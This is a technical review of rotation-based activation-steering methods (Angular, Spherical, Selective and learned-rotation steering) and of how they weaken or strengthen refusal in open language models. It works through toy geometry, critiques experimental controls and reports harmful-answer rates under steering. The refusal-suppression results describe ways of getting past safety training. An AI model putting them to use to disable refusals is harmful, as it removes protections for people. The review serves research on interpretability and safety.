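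Even though rotation preserves the norm, it can also produce an activation that the normalisation step could never have produced. Vu and Nguyen rotate activations after RMSNorm, whose outputs lie on an ellipsoid because of the learned gain. Suppose there are two coordinates and the gain stretches the first by a factor of 2, so the outputs lie on an ellipse through $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Rotating $(2,0)$ by 90° gives $(0,2)$, which has the same norm but lies well outside the ellipse.

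### Turning towards a direction

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, do without a fixed plane and turn each activation directly towards a target direction. They tested the method on truthfulness and on other question-answering tasks, but not on refusal. Their target $\mu$ is the difference in means between activations for correct and incorrect answers, scaled to length 1. With $\hat h=h/\lVert h\rVert$ and $\theta=\arccos(\mu^{\top}\hat h)$, the method covers a fraction $t$ of the angle between the activation and the target:

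$$h'=\lVert h\rVert\left[\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat h+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\mu\right].$$

This is the formula that Pham and Nguyen used for their last step, with the target direction in place of the reflection.

To move $h$ away from refusal, let $\mu=(-1,0,0)$. The angle between $h$ and $\mu$ is 103.3°, and rotating halfway ($t=\tfrac12$) gives about $(-8.06,3.22,9.67)$. Rotating all the way gives $(-13,0,0)$, which preserves the norm but nothing else about the prompt. Rotating to 180° in the fixed plane instead gives $(-5,0,12)$ and leaves the third coordinate unchanged. You et al. distinguish their method from Angular Steering on the grounds that theirs does not project activations onto a two-dimensional plane. But each rotation still happens in the plane containing $h$ and $\mu$. Vu and Nguyen had rejected this kind of plane for refusal, and the example shows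 one reason for their caution, since the components of $h$ outside the refusal direction shrink as it rotates toward $\mu$.

You et al. describe the path as a geodesic, and it is the shortest path on a sphere. The sphere contains every possible direction and is the same whatever the prompts are, so following the path requires no knowledge of how harmful or harmless prompts are arranged. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also works on a sphere, but it steers towards regions where desired activations are dense and undesired ones are sparse, so the shape of the classes can influence the path.

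Spherical Steering also includes a gate that sets $t$ separately for each activation. It compares how well the activation aligns with $\mu$ and with the opposite direction, $-\mu$, using a formula borrowed from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere:

$$p_{+}=\frac{e^{\kappa\mu^{\top}\hat h}}{e^{\kappa\mu^{\top}\hat h}+e^{-\kappa\mu^{\top}\hat h}},\qquad p_{-}=1-p_{+},\qquad \delta=p_{-}-p_{+}.$$

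The score $\delta$ runs from −1 for an activation that already points towards the target to 1 for one that points away from it. The gate stays closed up to a threshold $\beta$ and then opens gradually:

$$t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \delta\le\beta,\\[2pt] \min\!\left(1,\;\alpha\,\dfrac{\delta-\beta}{1-\beta}\right) & \text{if } \delta>\beta.\end{cases}$$

$\alpha$ limits how far an activation can turn, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the score responds to alignment. With $\kappa=20$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0$, the score for $(3,4,12)$ is almost exactly 1, so $t$ is about 0.5 and the activation turns halfway, as above. The score for $(-5,0,12)$ is almost exactly −1, so that activation does not turn.

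The score simplifies to $\delta=-\tanh(\kappa\mu^{\top}\hat h)$, so the gate opens whenever $\mu^{\top}\hat h$ falls below $-\mathrm{artanh}(\beta)/\kappa$. This is a single cut-off on the cosine similarity with one direction, which gives a flat boundary for normalised activations. With $\kappa=20$, the score rises from 0 to 0.9 within about 4° of perpendicular to $\mu$, so the gate is close to a softened version of Vu and Nguyen's mask. The gate also makes comparisons with other methods harder to interpret. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), which used the gate with $\kappa=20$, cautions that some of its results mix the effect of rotation with the effect of the gate.

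### When addition and ablation are rotations

Vu and Nguyen also argue that Angular Steering generalises additive steering and directional ablation. Their derivation splits $h$ into a part along the unit refusal direction $\hat r$ and a perpendicular part $h_{\perp}$. Adding $\alpha\hat r$ changes only the first part, so the result stays in the plane that contains $h$ and $\hat r$. If one then restores the original norm, the whole operation is a rotation in that plane. It ends at an angle from $\hat r$ whose tangent is

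$$\frac{\lVert h_{\perp}\rVert}{\hat r^{\top}h+\alpha}.$$

A large positive $\alpha$ brings this angle close to 0°, and a large negative one brings it close to 180°. Ablation always makes the angle 90°. It changes $h$ to $(0,4,12)$, whose norm is 12.65, and rescaling that vector to norm 13 gives $(0,4.11,12.33)$.

The derivation is correct for the plane that contains $h$ and $\hat r$, but Angular Steering rotates in a fixed plane, where a target of 90° gives $(0,5,12)$. This rotation moves all the length from axis 1 to axis 2, whereas ablation with rescaling spreads it proportionally over all the remaining coordinates. No other angle in the fixed plane reproduces ablation either. Rotation keeps the in-plane length at 5 and the third coordinate at 12, so when the first coordinate is 0, the second must be 5 or −5.

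Apart from the starting point, a fixed-plane rotation of $h$ matches additive steering at only one target angle, 126.9°. Additive steering never changes the second and third coordinates, so the two can match only where the rotation leaves the second coordinate at 4. The result at 126.9° is $(-3,4,12)$, which is also the result of subtracting 6 along axis 1 and of Pham and Nguyen's reflection. A fixed-plane rotation reproduces the other cases only for an activation that lies entirely in the plane.

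Later descriptions have blurred the difference between rotating in a fixed plane and rotating in the activation's own plane. *ORBIT* (2026), which extends rotation to several behaviours at once, describes Angular Steering as a rotation in the activation's own plane, with ablation as the 90° case. Vu and Nguyen switched to that plane when they compared the refusal results of rotation, addition and ablation, so their comparison does not test whether rotation in the fixed plane generalises the older methods.

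Spherical Steering does have an exact counterpart in addition. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compare several methods in the plane that contains the activation and the steering direction. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between $h$ and a unit direction $s$, then adding $\alpha s$ with

$$\alpha=\lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-c\right)$$

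brings the cosine similarity to any chosen value $\gamma$ between −1 and 1. They point out that if one then restores the norm, the result is identical to a spherical rotation.

The halfway turn above can be reproduced by addition and rescaling. Subtracting 13 from the first coordinate of $h$ gives $(-10,4,12)$, whose norm is 16.12, and scaling that back to norm 13 gives $(-8.06,3.22,9.67)$, the same result as the rotation. In the residual stream, normalisation gives the next block the same input with or without this rescaling, so the two versions can differ only in their effect on the running sum. Ordinary additive steering also uses the same $\alpha$ for every activation, while the rotation in effect uses a different one for each. If Spherical Steering outperforms ordinary addition, either difference could be the reason, and neither involves curved classes.

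### Linear maps and curved paths

The table shows the main operations applied to both example activations. A map is linear if transforming a sum gives the same result as transforming each part and then adding.

| Operation | $(3,4,12)$ becomes | $(-5,0,12)$ becomes | Linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset rotation by 90° | $(-4,3,12)$ | $(0,-5,12)$ | Yes |
| Target-angle rotation to 90° | $(0,5,12)$ | $(0,5,12)$ | No |
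| Target-angle rotation to 90° with mask | $(0,5,12)$ | $(-5,0,12)$ | No |
| Ablation of axis 1 | $(0,4,12)$ | $(0,0,12)$ | Yes |
| Subtracting 6 along axis 1 | $(-3,4,12)$ | $(-11,0,12)$ | Linear plus a constant |
| Gated spherical rotation, halfway | $(-8.06,3.22,9.67)$ | $(-5,0,12)$ | No |

Offset rotation moves each activation along an arc, but it is a linear map, because it multiplies every activation by the same matrix $R$. If a linear probe with weights $w$ reads the rotated activation, its score is

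$$w^{\top}(Rh)=(R^{\top}w)^{\top}h,$$

which is the score of another linear probe on the original activation. Rotation therefore turns flat boundaries into flat boundaries and curved ones into equally curved ones. One could get the same effect by leaving the activations alone and multiplying $R$ into the weight matrices that read them. Whether offset rotation succeeds in changing refusal has no bearing on which kind of boundary the model has.

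Target-angle rotation is not linear. A linear map would send $-h$ to the negative of wherever it sends $h$, but a target of 90° sends $(3,4,12)$ to $(0,5,12)$ and $(-3,-4,-12)$ to $(0,5,-12)$, not $(0,-5,-12)$. A nonlinear edit can still work on a linear representation. Suppose a model refuses whenever the coordinate along the refusal direction is above 1. Rotating the example activation to a target angle $\theta$ makes that coordinate $5\cos\theta$, so the model would refuse at angles within 78.5° of the refusal direction and comply at all others. Vu and Nguyen observed this general pattern, an arc of refusal opposite an arc of compliance, and a flat boundary is enough to explain it.

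Their own case for rotation also assumes linear features. They argue that features correspond to nearly perpendicular directions, that an activation is a weighted sum of these directions, and that its projection onto a direction measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. The ideal steering plane would then contain the refusal direction and be perpendicular to unrelated features, so rotating an activation in it would leave those features unchanged.

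A sweep around the circle could still reveal a curved boundary, because a flat one can cross the circle at most twice and so divides it into at most one arc of refusal and one of compliance. If rotating a single activation in a single layer produced two separate arcs of refusal, the boundary in that layer could not be flat. Dang and Ngo report two separate peaks of harmful compliance in the Gemma 2 models, but they rotated several layers at once and averaged over prompts that started at different angles. Either choice could produce a second peak even if the boundary in every layer were flat.

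## Experiments that rotate activations to change refusal

Three studies have rotated activations specifically to change refusal, and each involved choosing which layers to rotate. The first two based their designs on how activations change with depth.

### What changes from layer to layer

In all six models that Vu and Nguyen tested, activation norms grow steeply with depth, because every block adds to the same residual stream. Dang and Ngo describe the growth in Qwen2.5-7B as fast in the early layers, slow in the middle and fast again near the output. Harmful and harmless prompts have similar norms throughout, so the norm alone does little to distinguish them.

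This growth makes additive steering hard to tune. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to an activation of norm 20 turns it by 27°, but adding the same vector to an activation of norm 200 turns it by only 3°. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each layer's refusal vector by the average norm at that layer. Rotating by a fixed angle also avoids the problem. However, Vu and Nguyen rotate just after the normalisation step, which has already removed the growth, so adding a fixed-length vector there would avoid most of the problem too.

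The refusal direction also changes with depth. The distance between the harmful and harmless averages rises through the early and middle layers, levels off, and then jumps near the output. Vu and Nguyen suspect that the jump reflects a last filtering step before the model picks a token, so they left that measurement out. Directions from layers with a strong refusal signal have high cosine similarities with each other.

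The smooth turn between layers, described earlier, is evidence for one of the four meanings of "nonlinear", but chance alone can produce such a turn. If each block added an independent random vector of the same length to the difference between the classes, the directions after blocks $k$ and $m$, with $k<m$, would have a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{k/m}$. In a model with 56 blocks, the similarity with the final direction would be 0.71 after block 28, a turn of 45°, and 0.94 after block 50. Vu and Nguyen do not compare their measurements with such a baseline.

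The third measurement is the sign of each class average along the refusal direction. Dang and Ngo projected both averages onto a single direction and found opposite signs mainly in the middle layers, with weaker separation in the late layers. They treat opposite signs as an indication that a layer represents refusal well.

The sign is a poor measure of separation, though. Along a layer's own refusal direction, the harmful average is always higher than the harmless one by construction, so whether their signs differ depends on where zero falls. A layer with averages of 5 and 2 fails the test, even though its averages are farther apart than those of a layer that passes with 0.1 and −0.1.

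Opposite signs do matter for rotation, because a rotation pivots around the origin. A half-turn swaps averages of 3 and −3, but it moves a harmful average of 5 to −5, far beyond a harmless average of 2. The rule may therefore select layers where rotation works well, whether or not refusal is represented most clearly there.

### Sweeping the circle

Vu and Nguyen tested Angular Steering on three Qwen2.5 models, two Llama 3 models and Gemma-2-9B, which range from 3 to 14 billion parameters. They computed the steering plane from 416 AdvBench prompts and 512 Alpaca prompts, and tested on the other 104 AdvBench prompts. In the main experiment, they applied target-angle rotation, with the mask, before every attention and MLP block, and moved the target angle around the circle in steps of 10°.

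Every model had an arc of angles where it mostly refused and an opposite arc where it refused much less and gave more harmful answers. A larger model sorted the answers into four types:

- refusals
- redirections, which neither agree nor refuse but offer something harmless
- indirect answers, which begin reluctantly and then comply
- direct answers

In five of the six models, refusals dominated one arc, and redirections became common towards its edge, followed by direct or indirect answers. Gemma-2-9B showed the same trend, but most weakly.

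A flat boundary can also produce this gradual change. In the earlier example, the model stops refusing a prompt whose activation has in-plane length 5 at 78.5° from the refusal direction, and it would stop refusing one with length 2 at 60°. Averaged over many prompts, refusal fades gradually even though each prompt has a sharp cut-off. Results for individual prompts would show how much of the change comes from this averaging.

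The refusing arc is also weak evidence that rotation can strengthen refusal. The unmodified models already refused in 79–100% of their answers, as measured by a search for refusal phrases, so most had little room to refuse more. Vu and Nguyen do not report how often the steered models refused harmless requests.

Control may be less fine-grained for other behaviours. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applied target-angle rotation to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found an average improvement of only 2.2 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the method rotating every activation to the same angle regardless of the input, which suits a yes-or-no behaviour like refusal better than a graded one. However, the experiment rotated activations at only one layer, which could also explain the difference.

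### Rotation compared with addition and ablation

To compare rotation with the older methods, Vu and Nguyen applied each method in all layers, in the plane containing the activation and the refusal direction. They tuned the angle for rotation and the strength for addition. In each model, the HarmBench classifier labeled exactly the same share of answers harmful for rotation as for addition, from 62.5% in Gemma-2-9B to 87.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. A second classifier, Llama Guard 3, gave rotation and addition slightly different scores in two of the models, so the answers were probably not all identical.

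This result fits the mathematics, since addition followed by rescaling is a rotation in that plane. It also means rotation was no more effective than well-tuned addition. Rotation's practical advantage is that its angle has a limited range, while the strength of an addition has no natural limit and may need a different value in each layer.

Directional ablation did much worse, with harmful answers in 0–39% of cases. It did not raise the rate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Arditi and colleagues, who found ablation effective, picked their direction by testing candidates, whereas Vu and Nguyen picked theirs by similarity alone. Vu and Nguyen's ablation results may therefore reflect a poor choice of direction more than a weakness of ablation.

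Results for Gemma-2-9B also vary greatly between studies. Dang and Ngo got harmful answers to 67% of prompts with the masked version in the fixed plane. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, report a success rate below 10% for Angular Steering in the same model. They argue that a fixed plane limits how closely an activation can align with the target. In the earlier example, $(3,4,12)$ has an in-plane length of 5 and a norm of 13, so no rotation in the plane can bring its cosine similarity with the refusal direction below about −0.38. Dang and Ngo got a large effect despite this limit, so the disagreement probably comes at least partly from how each group chose the angle and plane.

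### The random-plane control

Rotating activations in any plane might disturb a model enough to change its answers, so Vu and Nguyen repeated the sweep in a plane spanned by two random directions. Refusal barely changed in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, refusal changed erratically, and the answers were often incoherent or irrelevant.

Rotating in a random plane is a weak control because such a plane contains very little of any activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, where activations have 3,584 coordinates, the projection of an activation onto a random plane typically has about $\sqrt{2/3584}\approx 2.4\%$ of the activation's length. Even a half-turn in that plane moves the activation by less than 5% of its norm. The result shows that a tiny change has little effect, but not that refusal depends on the plane chosen for steering in particular. A stronger control would rotate in a plane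 that contains just as much of the activation but comes from an unrelated contrast, such as cooking questions against history questions.

Vu and Nguyen also kept the refusal direction and replaced only the second axis of the rotation plane with a random direction. Steering became weaker and less smooth in most models, although it still worked well in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.2-3B the effect remained clear, but the range of angles that produced refusals shifted. They conclude that even a partly misaligned plane distorts steering.

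The weaker effect could also come from a smaller change to the activation. In the original plane, rotating $(3,4,12)$ to 180° moves its first coordinate from 3 to −5, because the second coordinate adds to the activation's length in the plane. With a random second axis, the second coordinate would be close to zero, so the same rotation would move the first coordinate only to about −3. The original second axis may therefore help by making the change larger, even if it has nothing to do with refusal.

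### Benchmarks and small models

Vu and Nguyen also ran six benchmarks, shortened to 100 questions each, at every angle. Most models scored close to their unsteered level, but Qwen2.5-3B's scores fell across about a third of the circle. Some steered scores were higher than the originals. With 100 questions, a score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so small gains and losses could be due to chance.

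Without the mask, the 7B to 14B models produced coherent text at every angle, but the two 3B models often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Some of this incoherent text contained refusal phrases in other languages, mainly Chinese for Qwen2.5-3B, although the prompts were in English. The mask made the text much more stable. Vu and Nguyen suggest that small models have less capacity to keep features separate, so the steering plane contains other features as well as refusal.

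### What the scores measure

Incoherent text can also distort the measurements. Substring matching, the simplest score, counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Gibberish and refusals in Chinese contain no such phrase, so both count as successful steering.

Dang and Ngo's results for Gemma-2-2B show that a low refusal rate can be misleading. Under unmasked target-angle rotation, the model refused none of the 104 harmful prompts, but the HarmBench classifier found no harmful answers either. The model had stopped answering anything sensibly, and its accuracy on five benchmarks was at most 1%.

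Harm classifiers do not always detect this. PolyGuard, another classifier in that study, labelled all of the same answers harmful. Dang and Ngo examined such cases and concluded that PolyGuard tends to flag repetitive or garbled text as unsafe. Classifiers can also give different results on coherent text because their standards for harm differ. In Vu and Nguyen's comparison, Llama Guard 3 labelled 99% of the rotated Qwen2.5-3B's answers harmful, while the HarmBench classifier labelled 66%.

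The test set is another weakness. Both studies tested on 104 AdvBench prompts and also took the harmful prompts for computing the direction from AdvBench. The results may not hold for requests phrased differently, just as probes trained on one collection often fail on another. A rate near 75% on 104 prompts also has a standard error of about 4 points. Dang and Ngo report each method at its best-scoring angle, apparently chosen on these same prompts, so part of each score may be luck.

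### Selective Steering

Dang and Ngo published Selective Steering in January 2026. It applies offset rotation without a mask, only in layers where the class averages have opposite signs. They tested it on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, although parts of the paper refer to nine models. The table gives the share of answers that the HarmBench classifier judged harmful. Both versions of target-angle rotation ran in all layers.

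| Model | Target angle, no mask | Target angle, mask | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.2% | 76.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.7% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.5% | 39.4% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 74.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
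| Average | 47.2% | 72.2% | 80.0% |

The abstract reports a success rate 5.5 times as high as that of earlier methods, but this figure comes only from the comparison with the unmasked baseline in Qwen2.5-1.5B (74.0% against 13.5%). The gain over the masked version is 1.9-fold in that model, and there is no gain in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. The two smaller Qwen models account for more than three quarters of the average improvement over the masked version. In Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, the difference is a single prompt.

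This ranking sometimes changes with a different judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, a language model judged 82% of answers harmful with Selective Steering, 88% with the masked version and 90% with the unmasked one.

The baseline results for additive steering and unmasked rotation are identical to four decimal places on all four measures in all eight models. Two different edits could match on a few of these 32 results by chance, but not on all of them. The paper most likely reports one set of results twice by mistake, in which case the 5.5-fold figure may have been calculated from the wrong baseline.

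The evidence for better text quality is stronger. Dang and Ngo measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in the answer, averaged over the whole circle. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 82% without the mask, 42% with the mask and 2% with Selective Steering. Repetition also fell greatly in the two smaller Qwen models, but in Llama-3.1-8B it was slightly higher with Selective Steering than with the other two methods.

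These averages somewhat favour offset rotation because they include offsets near 0°, which hardly change the model. Target-angle rotation has no such range, because it moves every activation it rotates to the same angle.

The capability tests avoid this issue by using each method's most effective angle. With Selective Steering, no reported benchmark score fell by more than 6 points. With the masked version, Gemma-2-2B's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 70% to 8%. In larger models such as Llama-3.1-8B, both methods mostly preserved the scores.

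Selective Steering has no mask, so it rotates harmless prompts as well. The benchmark scores suggest that this did not make the model refuse ordinary questions, at least exam questions, although a rotation that moves harmful prompts to the harmless side might be expected to move harmless prompts the other way. A flat boundary can explain this result. Suppose the boundary is the vertical axis, with a harmful prompt at $(3,4)$ and a harmless one at $(-3,4)$. Rotating both by 90° moves them to $(-4,3)$ and $(-4,-3)$, which are both on the harmless side.

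### Which part of the method helps?

Dang and Ngo tried to isolate the effect of layer selection by applying the same rotation to different sets of layers in three models. The models gave harmful answers in 68–85% of cases with the selected layers rotated, 28–55% with all layers rotated, 0–24% with the later half rotated, and at most 2% with the earlier half or a random half rotated.

Every condition used the angle that worked best for the selected layers. A different angle may have worked better for the other sets of layers, so the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of the rule.

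Another possible reason the random half failed almost completely is that it left out many of the important blocks. Rotating after normalisation changes the input to one block but not the residual stream, so every block outside the chosen set still receives the original activation and can still contribute to a refusal.

Researchers commonly choose which layers to steer by how well the classes separate there. *COSMIC* (2025) scores refusal directions in the layers where harmful and harmless activations are least alike, and *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) steers only in layers where the steering vector classifies its own training examples well enough. But good separation does not guarantee effective steering. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) added steering vectors for six persona traits in one, two or three layers of five models. When all chosen layers were steered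 at once, random layers did better than the most separable ones in 10 of 15 comparisons. These experiments added vectors rather than rotating activations and did not involve refusal, so they do not refute Dang and Ngo's rule. The rule still needs to be tested with the rotation angle tuned for each set of layers.

Dang and Ngo's second ablation compares the two formulas described earlier, using an angle tuned only for offset rotation. Offset rotation led to harmful answers in 68–85% of cases, and target-angle rotation did so in at most 3%.

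When the masked target-angle version used its own best angle, the same three models gave harmful answers in 39–70% of cases, even though this version ran in all layers. The ablation therefore provides no evidence for norm preservation. Selective Steering differs from the masked version in its formula, the layers it runs in and its lack of a mask, and no experiment in the paper tests these differences separately with proper tuning.

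### Learning the rotation

In August 2026, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, replaced the fixed plane with a larger subspace that they learned by training. For an activation with $d$ coordinates, the edit is

$$x' = x + B\,(Q-I)\,B^{\top}x.$$

The $n$ columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and $Q$ is an $n\times n$ rotation. The part of the activation outside the subspace stays the same. The method is a linear map that preserves the norm for any $n$, and with $n=2$ it is offset rotation. It is named after the Stiefel manifold, the set of all possible matrices $B$.

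Training begins with $Q=I$, so at first the edit does nothing. The researchers then adjust $B$ and $Q$ to make target answers to harmful prompts more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless prompts. The target answers are refusals if the aim is to strengthen refusal. After each step, the researchers correct $B$ and $Q$ so that the columns of $B$ stay perpendicular and $Q$ stays a rotation. The two variants of the method differ in how they correct $Q$.

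Bunin and colleagues tested three models: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Falcon3 base model with no safety training, and a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B hardened to refuse. The table shows the results for strengthening refusal in the first two. "Unsafe" is the share of answers to 200 harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe, and "maths" is accuracy on 100 grade-school problems. The trained direction comes from Wollschläger and colleagues' method, which also uses training but finds a single direction.

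| Method | DeepSeek unsafe | DeepSeek maths | Falcon3 unsafe | Falcon3 maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 60% | 73% | 60% |
| Angular Steering | 47% | 50% | 69% | 49% |
| Spherical Steering | 20% | 0% | 67% | 37% |
| Trained direction | 2% | 4% | 69% | 38% |
| Learned rotation, variant 1 | 1% | 58% | 20% | 56% |
| Learned rotation, variant 2 | 0% | 65% | 29% | 55% |

In the DeepSeek model, the trained direction prevented unsafe answers almost as well as the learned rotation, but the model lost nearly all of its ability to do mathematics. Spherical Steering reduced mathematical ability by a similar amount, and the model no longer wrote proper sentences. With the learned rotation, mathematical ability stayed close to its original level. In Falcon3, the learned rotation was the only method that reduced unsafe answers by more than a few points.

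The Falcon3 result is less impressive than the drop from 73% suggests. According to Bunin and colleagues, much of the base model's "unsafe" output was degenerate text, such as unrelated code, rather than real compliance. Some of the improvement therefore came from replacing irrelevant text with refusals. The hardened Qwen model could not improve on harmful prompts because it already refused all 200 of them. It also already refused 12 of 50 harmless prompts.

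The study did not measure whether strengthening refusal made the models refuse harmless requests too. The maths scores make it unlikely that the models refused everything, but the maths questions don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers also did not test the edit against attacks designed to defeat it, and they caution against reading the results as evidence of robustness.

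The paper also gives two accounts of how the strengthening edit was made, either by training on refusals, as above, or by reversing the rotation that weakens refusal. Reversing a rotation restores an activation that has already been rotated, but it does not necessarily strengthen refusal in one that has not. For example, a half-turn is its own inverse, so the reversed edit would be the same as the original. Bunin and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics does not guarantee the effect.

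The results for weakening refusal are more relevant to its geometry. With the better variant, unsafe answers rose from 52% to 90% in the DeepSeek model and from 73% to 92% in Falcon3. In the hardened Qwen model, they rose from 0% to 89%, but stayed at 0% with Angular Steering, Spherical Steering and the trained direction. The learned rotation is linear, so the other methods' failure is not evidence that refusal in this model is nonlinear. These results also don't prove that the model represents refusal in the learned subspace, because training on harmful answers could have created a new way to produce them.

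In the DeepSeek model, the researchers varied the size of the subspace. A learned two-dimensional rotation had almost no effect in either direction. The effect grew with more dimensions and levelled off at a few dozen, which is under 1% of the model's 3,584. Refusal may occupy many dimensions, or training may have failed to find a useful two-dimensional plane. Such a plane exists, because Angular Steering also uses two dimensions and raised unsafe answers in the same model from 52% to 72%. If $B$ starts out random, a two-dimensional subspace contains only about 2.4% of an activation's length, which gives training a weak signal, while one with a few dozen dimensions contains about 10%.

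The learned edits moved activations in directions nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Bunin and colleagues do not conclude from this that a single direction is insufficient, because unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions are almost perpendicular. They propose constraining the rotation towards the refusal direction and measuring how much of the effect is lost.

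## Side effects of rotation on vector length and unrelated features

Rotation keeps an activation's total length fixed, so increasing its component along the steering direction shrinks the rest of the vector. The example activation $(3,4,12)$ has norm 13 and a cosine similarity of 0.23 with axis 1. A spherical rotation that raises the similarity to 0.7 gives about $(9.1, 2.9, 8.8)$, which shrinks the second and third coordinates by 27%. Adding 9.4 along axis 1 reaches the same similarity at $(12.4, 4, 12)$, which leaves the other coordinates unchanged but makes the vector 36% longer. Which side effect does more harm depends on how the model uses length, which in turn depends on where the edit takes place.

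### Before or after the normalisation step

Vu and Nguyen base their case for preserving the norm on RMSNorm, which removes an activation's length before each block processes it. But then preserving the length in an earlier edit makes no difference to the block. The two results above, $(9.1, 2.9, 8.8)$ and $(12.4, 4, 12)$, point in the same direction, so they give the next block the same input.

Length in the residual stream matters because later blocks add to it. Suppose an edit multiplies an activation $x$ by $\beta$, and let $f$ stand for the next block together with its normalisation step. Since $f(\beta x)=f(x)$,

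$$\beta x+f(\beta x)=\beta\left(x+\frac{f(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The bracketed term is what the model would have computed from the original $x$ if the block's output had been divided by $\beta$. The same step works for every later block, and the final normalisation removes the factor in front. Making an activation 20% longer therefore has the same effect as reducing everything later blocks add to it by 17%, and making it shorter has the same effect as increasing what they add.

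Vu and Nguyen edit the copy of the activation that enters a block, after the normalisation step. Nothing rescales this copy before the block's weight matrices multiply it. In a Llama model, making the copy 20% longer at every token multiplies the attention scores by 1.44, because each score is a product of two vectors computed from such copies. Lengthening the MLP's input also changes its output. Preserving the norm here keeps the block's input at its usual scale, which is a better reason to preserve it than the one Vu and Nguyen give.

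The two placements also differ in how long an edit lasts. A vector added to the residual stream stays in the input to later blocks, whereas an edit to one block's input affects later blocks only through that block's output. Methods that edit block inputs therefore usually repeat the edit at every block.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) offers some direct evidence that placement matters. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a trained steering vector worked less well at layer 24 than at neighbouring layers, but training it just after the input normalisation of layer 25 largely closed the gap. These were additive vectors for reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ for rotation or refusal.

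### Separating angle from length

In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva tested the effects of angle and length separately on truthfulness (the TruthfulQA dataset), sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB, two sets of film reviews) and toxicity (CivilComments). They did not test refusal.

They write an activation with norm $r$ as

$$x=r\left(c\,s+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;v\right),$$

where $s$ is the unit steering direction, $c$ is the activation's cosine similarity with it, and $v$ is a unit vector along everything else in the activation. The six operations they compare change $c$, $r$ or both, and leave $v$ alone.

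| Operation | Result | Keeps the norm? | Same final angle for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $x+\alpha s$ | No | No |
| Addition, then rescaling | $r\,(x+\alpha s)/\lVert x+\alpha s\rVert$ | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | $x+\alpha_x s$, with $\alpha_x$ set for each token to reach similarity $\gamma$ | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a target | $r\,(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$ | Yes | Yes |
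| Rotation by a fixed angle | $r\,(\cos\theta'\,s+\sin\theta'\,v)$, with $\theta'=\max(\theta-\Delta\theta,0)$ | Yes | No |
| Rotation with scaling | $\beta r\,(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v)$ | Only if $\beta=1$ | Yes |

They set $\gamma$ to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for the operations with a target, and tuned the other operations until the average similarity reached the same value.

The seven models came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. Aparin and Gaintseva computed each direction as a difference in means over 256 pairs of positive and negative examples. They steered the residual stream at every token, but only at one layer, three quarters of the way through the model. They measured side effects with 300 MMLU questions and with perplexity on 200 passages of ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and they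 report it as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

The researchers first used linear probes to test whether an activation's length carries information about the concepts. Probes on raw activations were 58–93% accurate, depending on the model and dataset. Scaling every activation to length 1 changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes that received only the length were 45–58% accurate, close to the 50% expected by chance.

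This result is less informative for the Llama and Qwen models than for Gemma. In Llama and Qwen, the norms of the last prompt tokens at the steered layer typically varied by only 5–15% around their mean, so scaling them to length 1 hardly changed the data. Gemma's norms varied by about 50% on average, and the result held there too, although Gemma's probes were the least accurate. Also, a linear probe on length alone can detect only whether one class tends to have longer vectors than the other, so it would miss a class whose lengths were just unusually spread out.

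### When a longer vector helps

Aparin and Gaintseva next fixed the angle and varied only the vector's length. The table compares keeping the norm exactly the same with making the vector 20% longer, the largest scaling they tried. The task gain is the average improvement in the concept being steered, in percentage points.

| Target similarity $\gamma$ | Perplexity, same norm | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, same norm | Task gain, 20% longer |
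|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.12× | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71× | 1.69× | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98× | 6.21× | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8× | 83.5× | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At the strongest setting, the longer vector reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the task gain by just over one point. It gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons at that setting, so the average does not depend on a few extreme cases.

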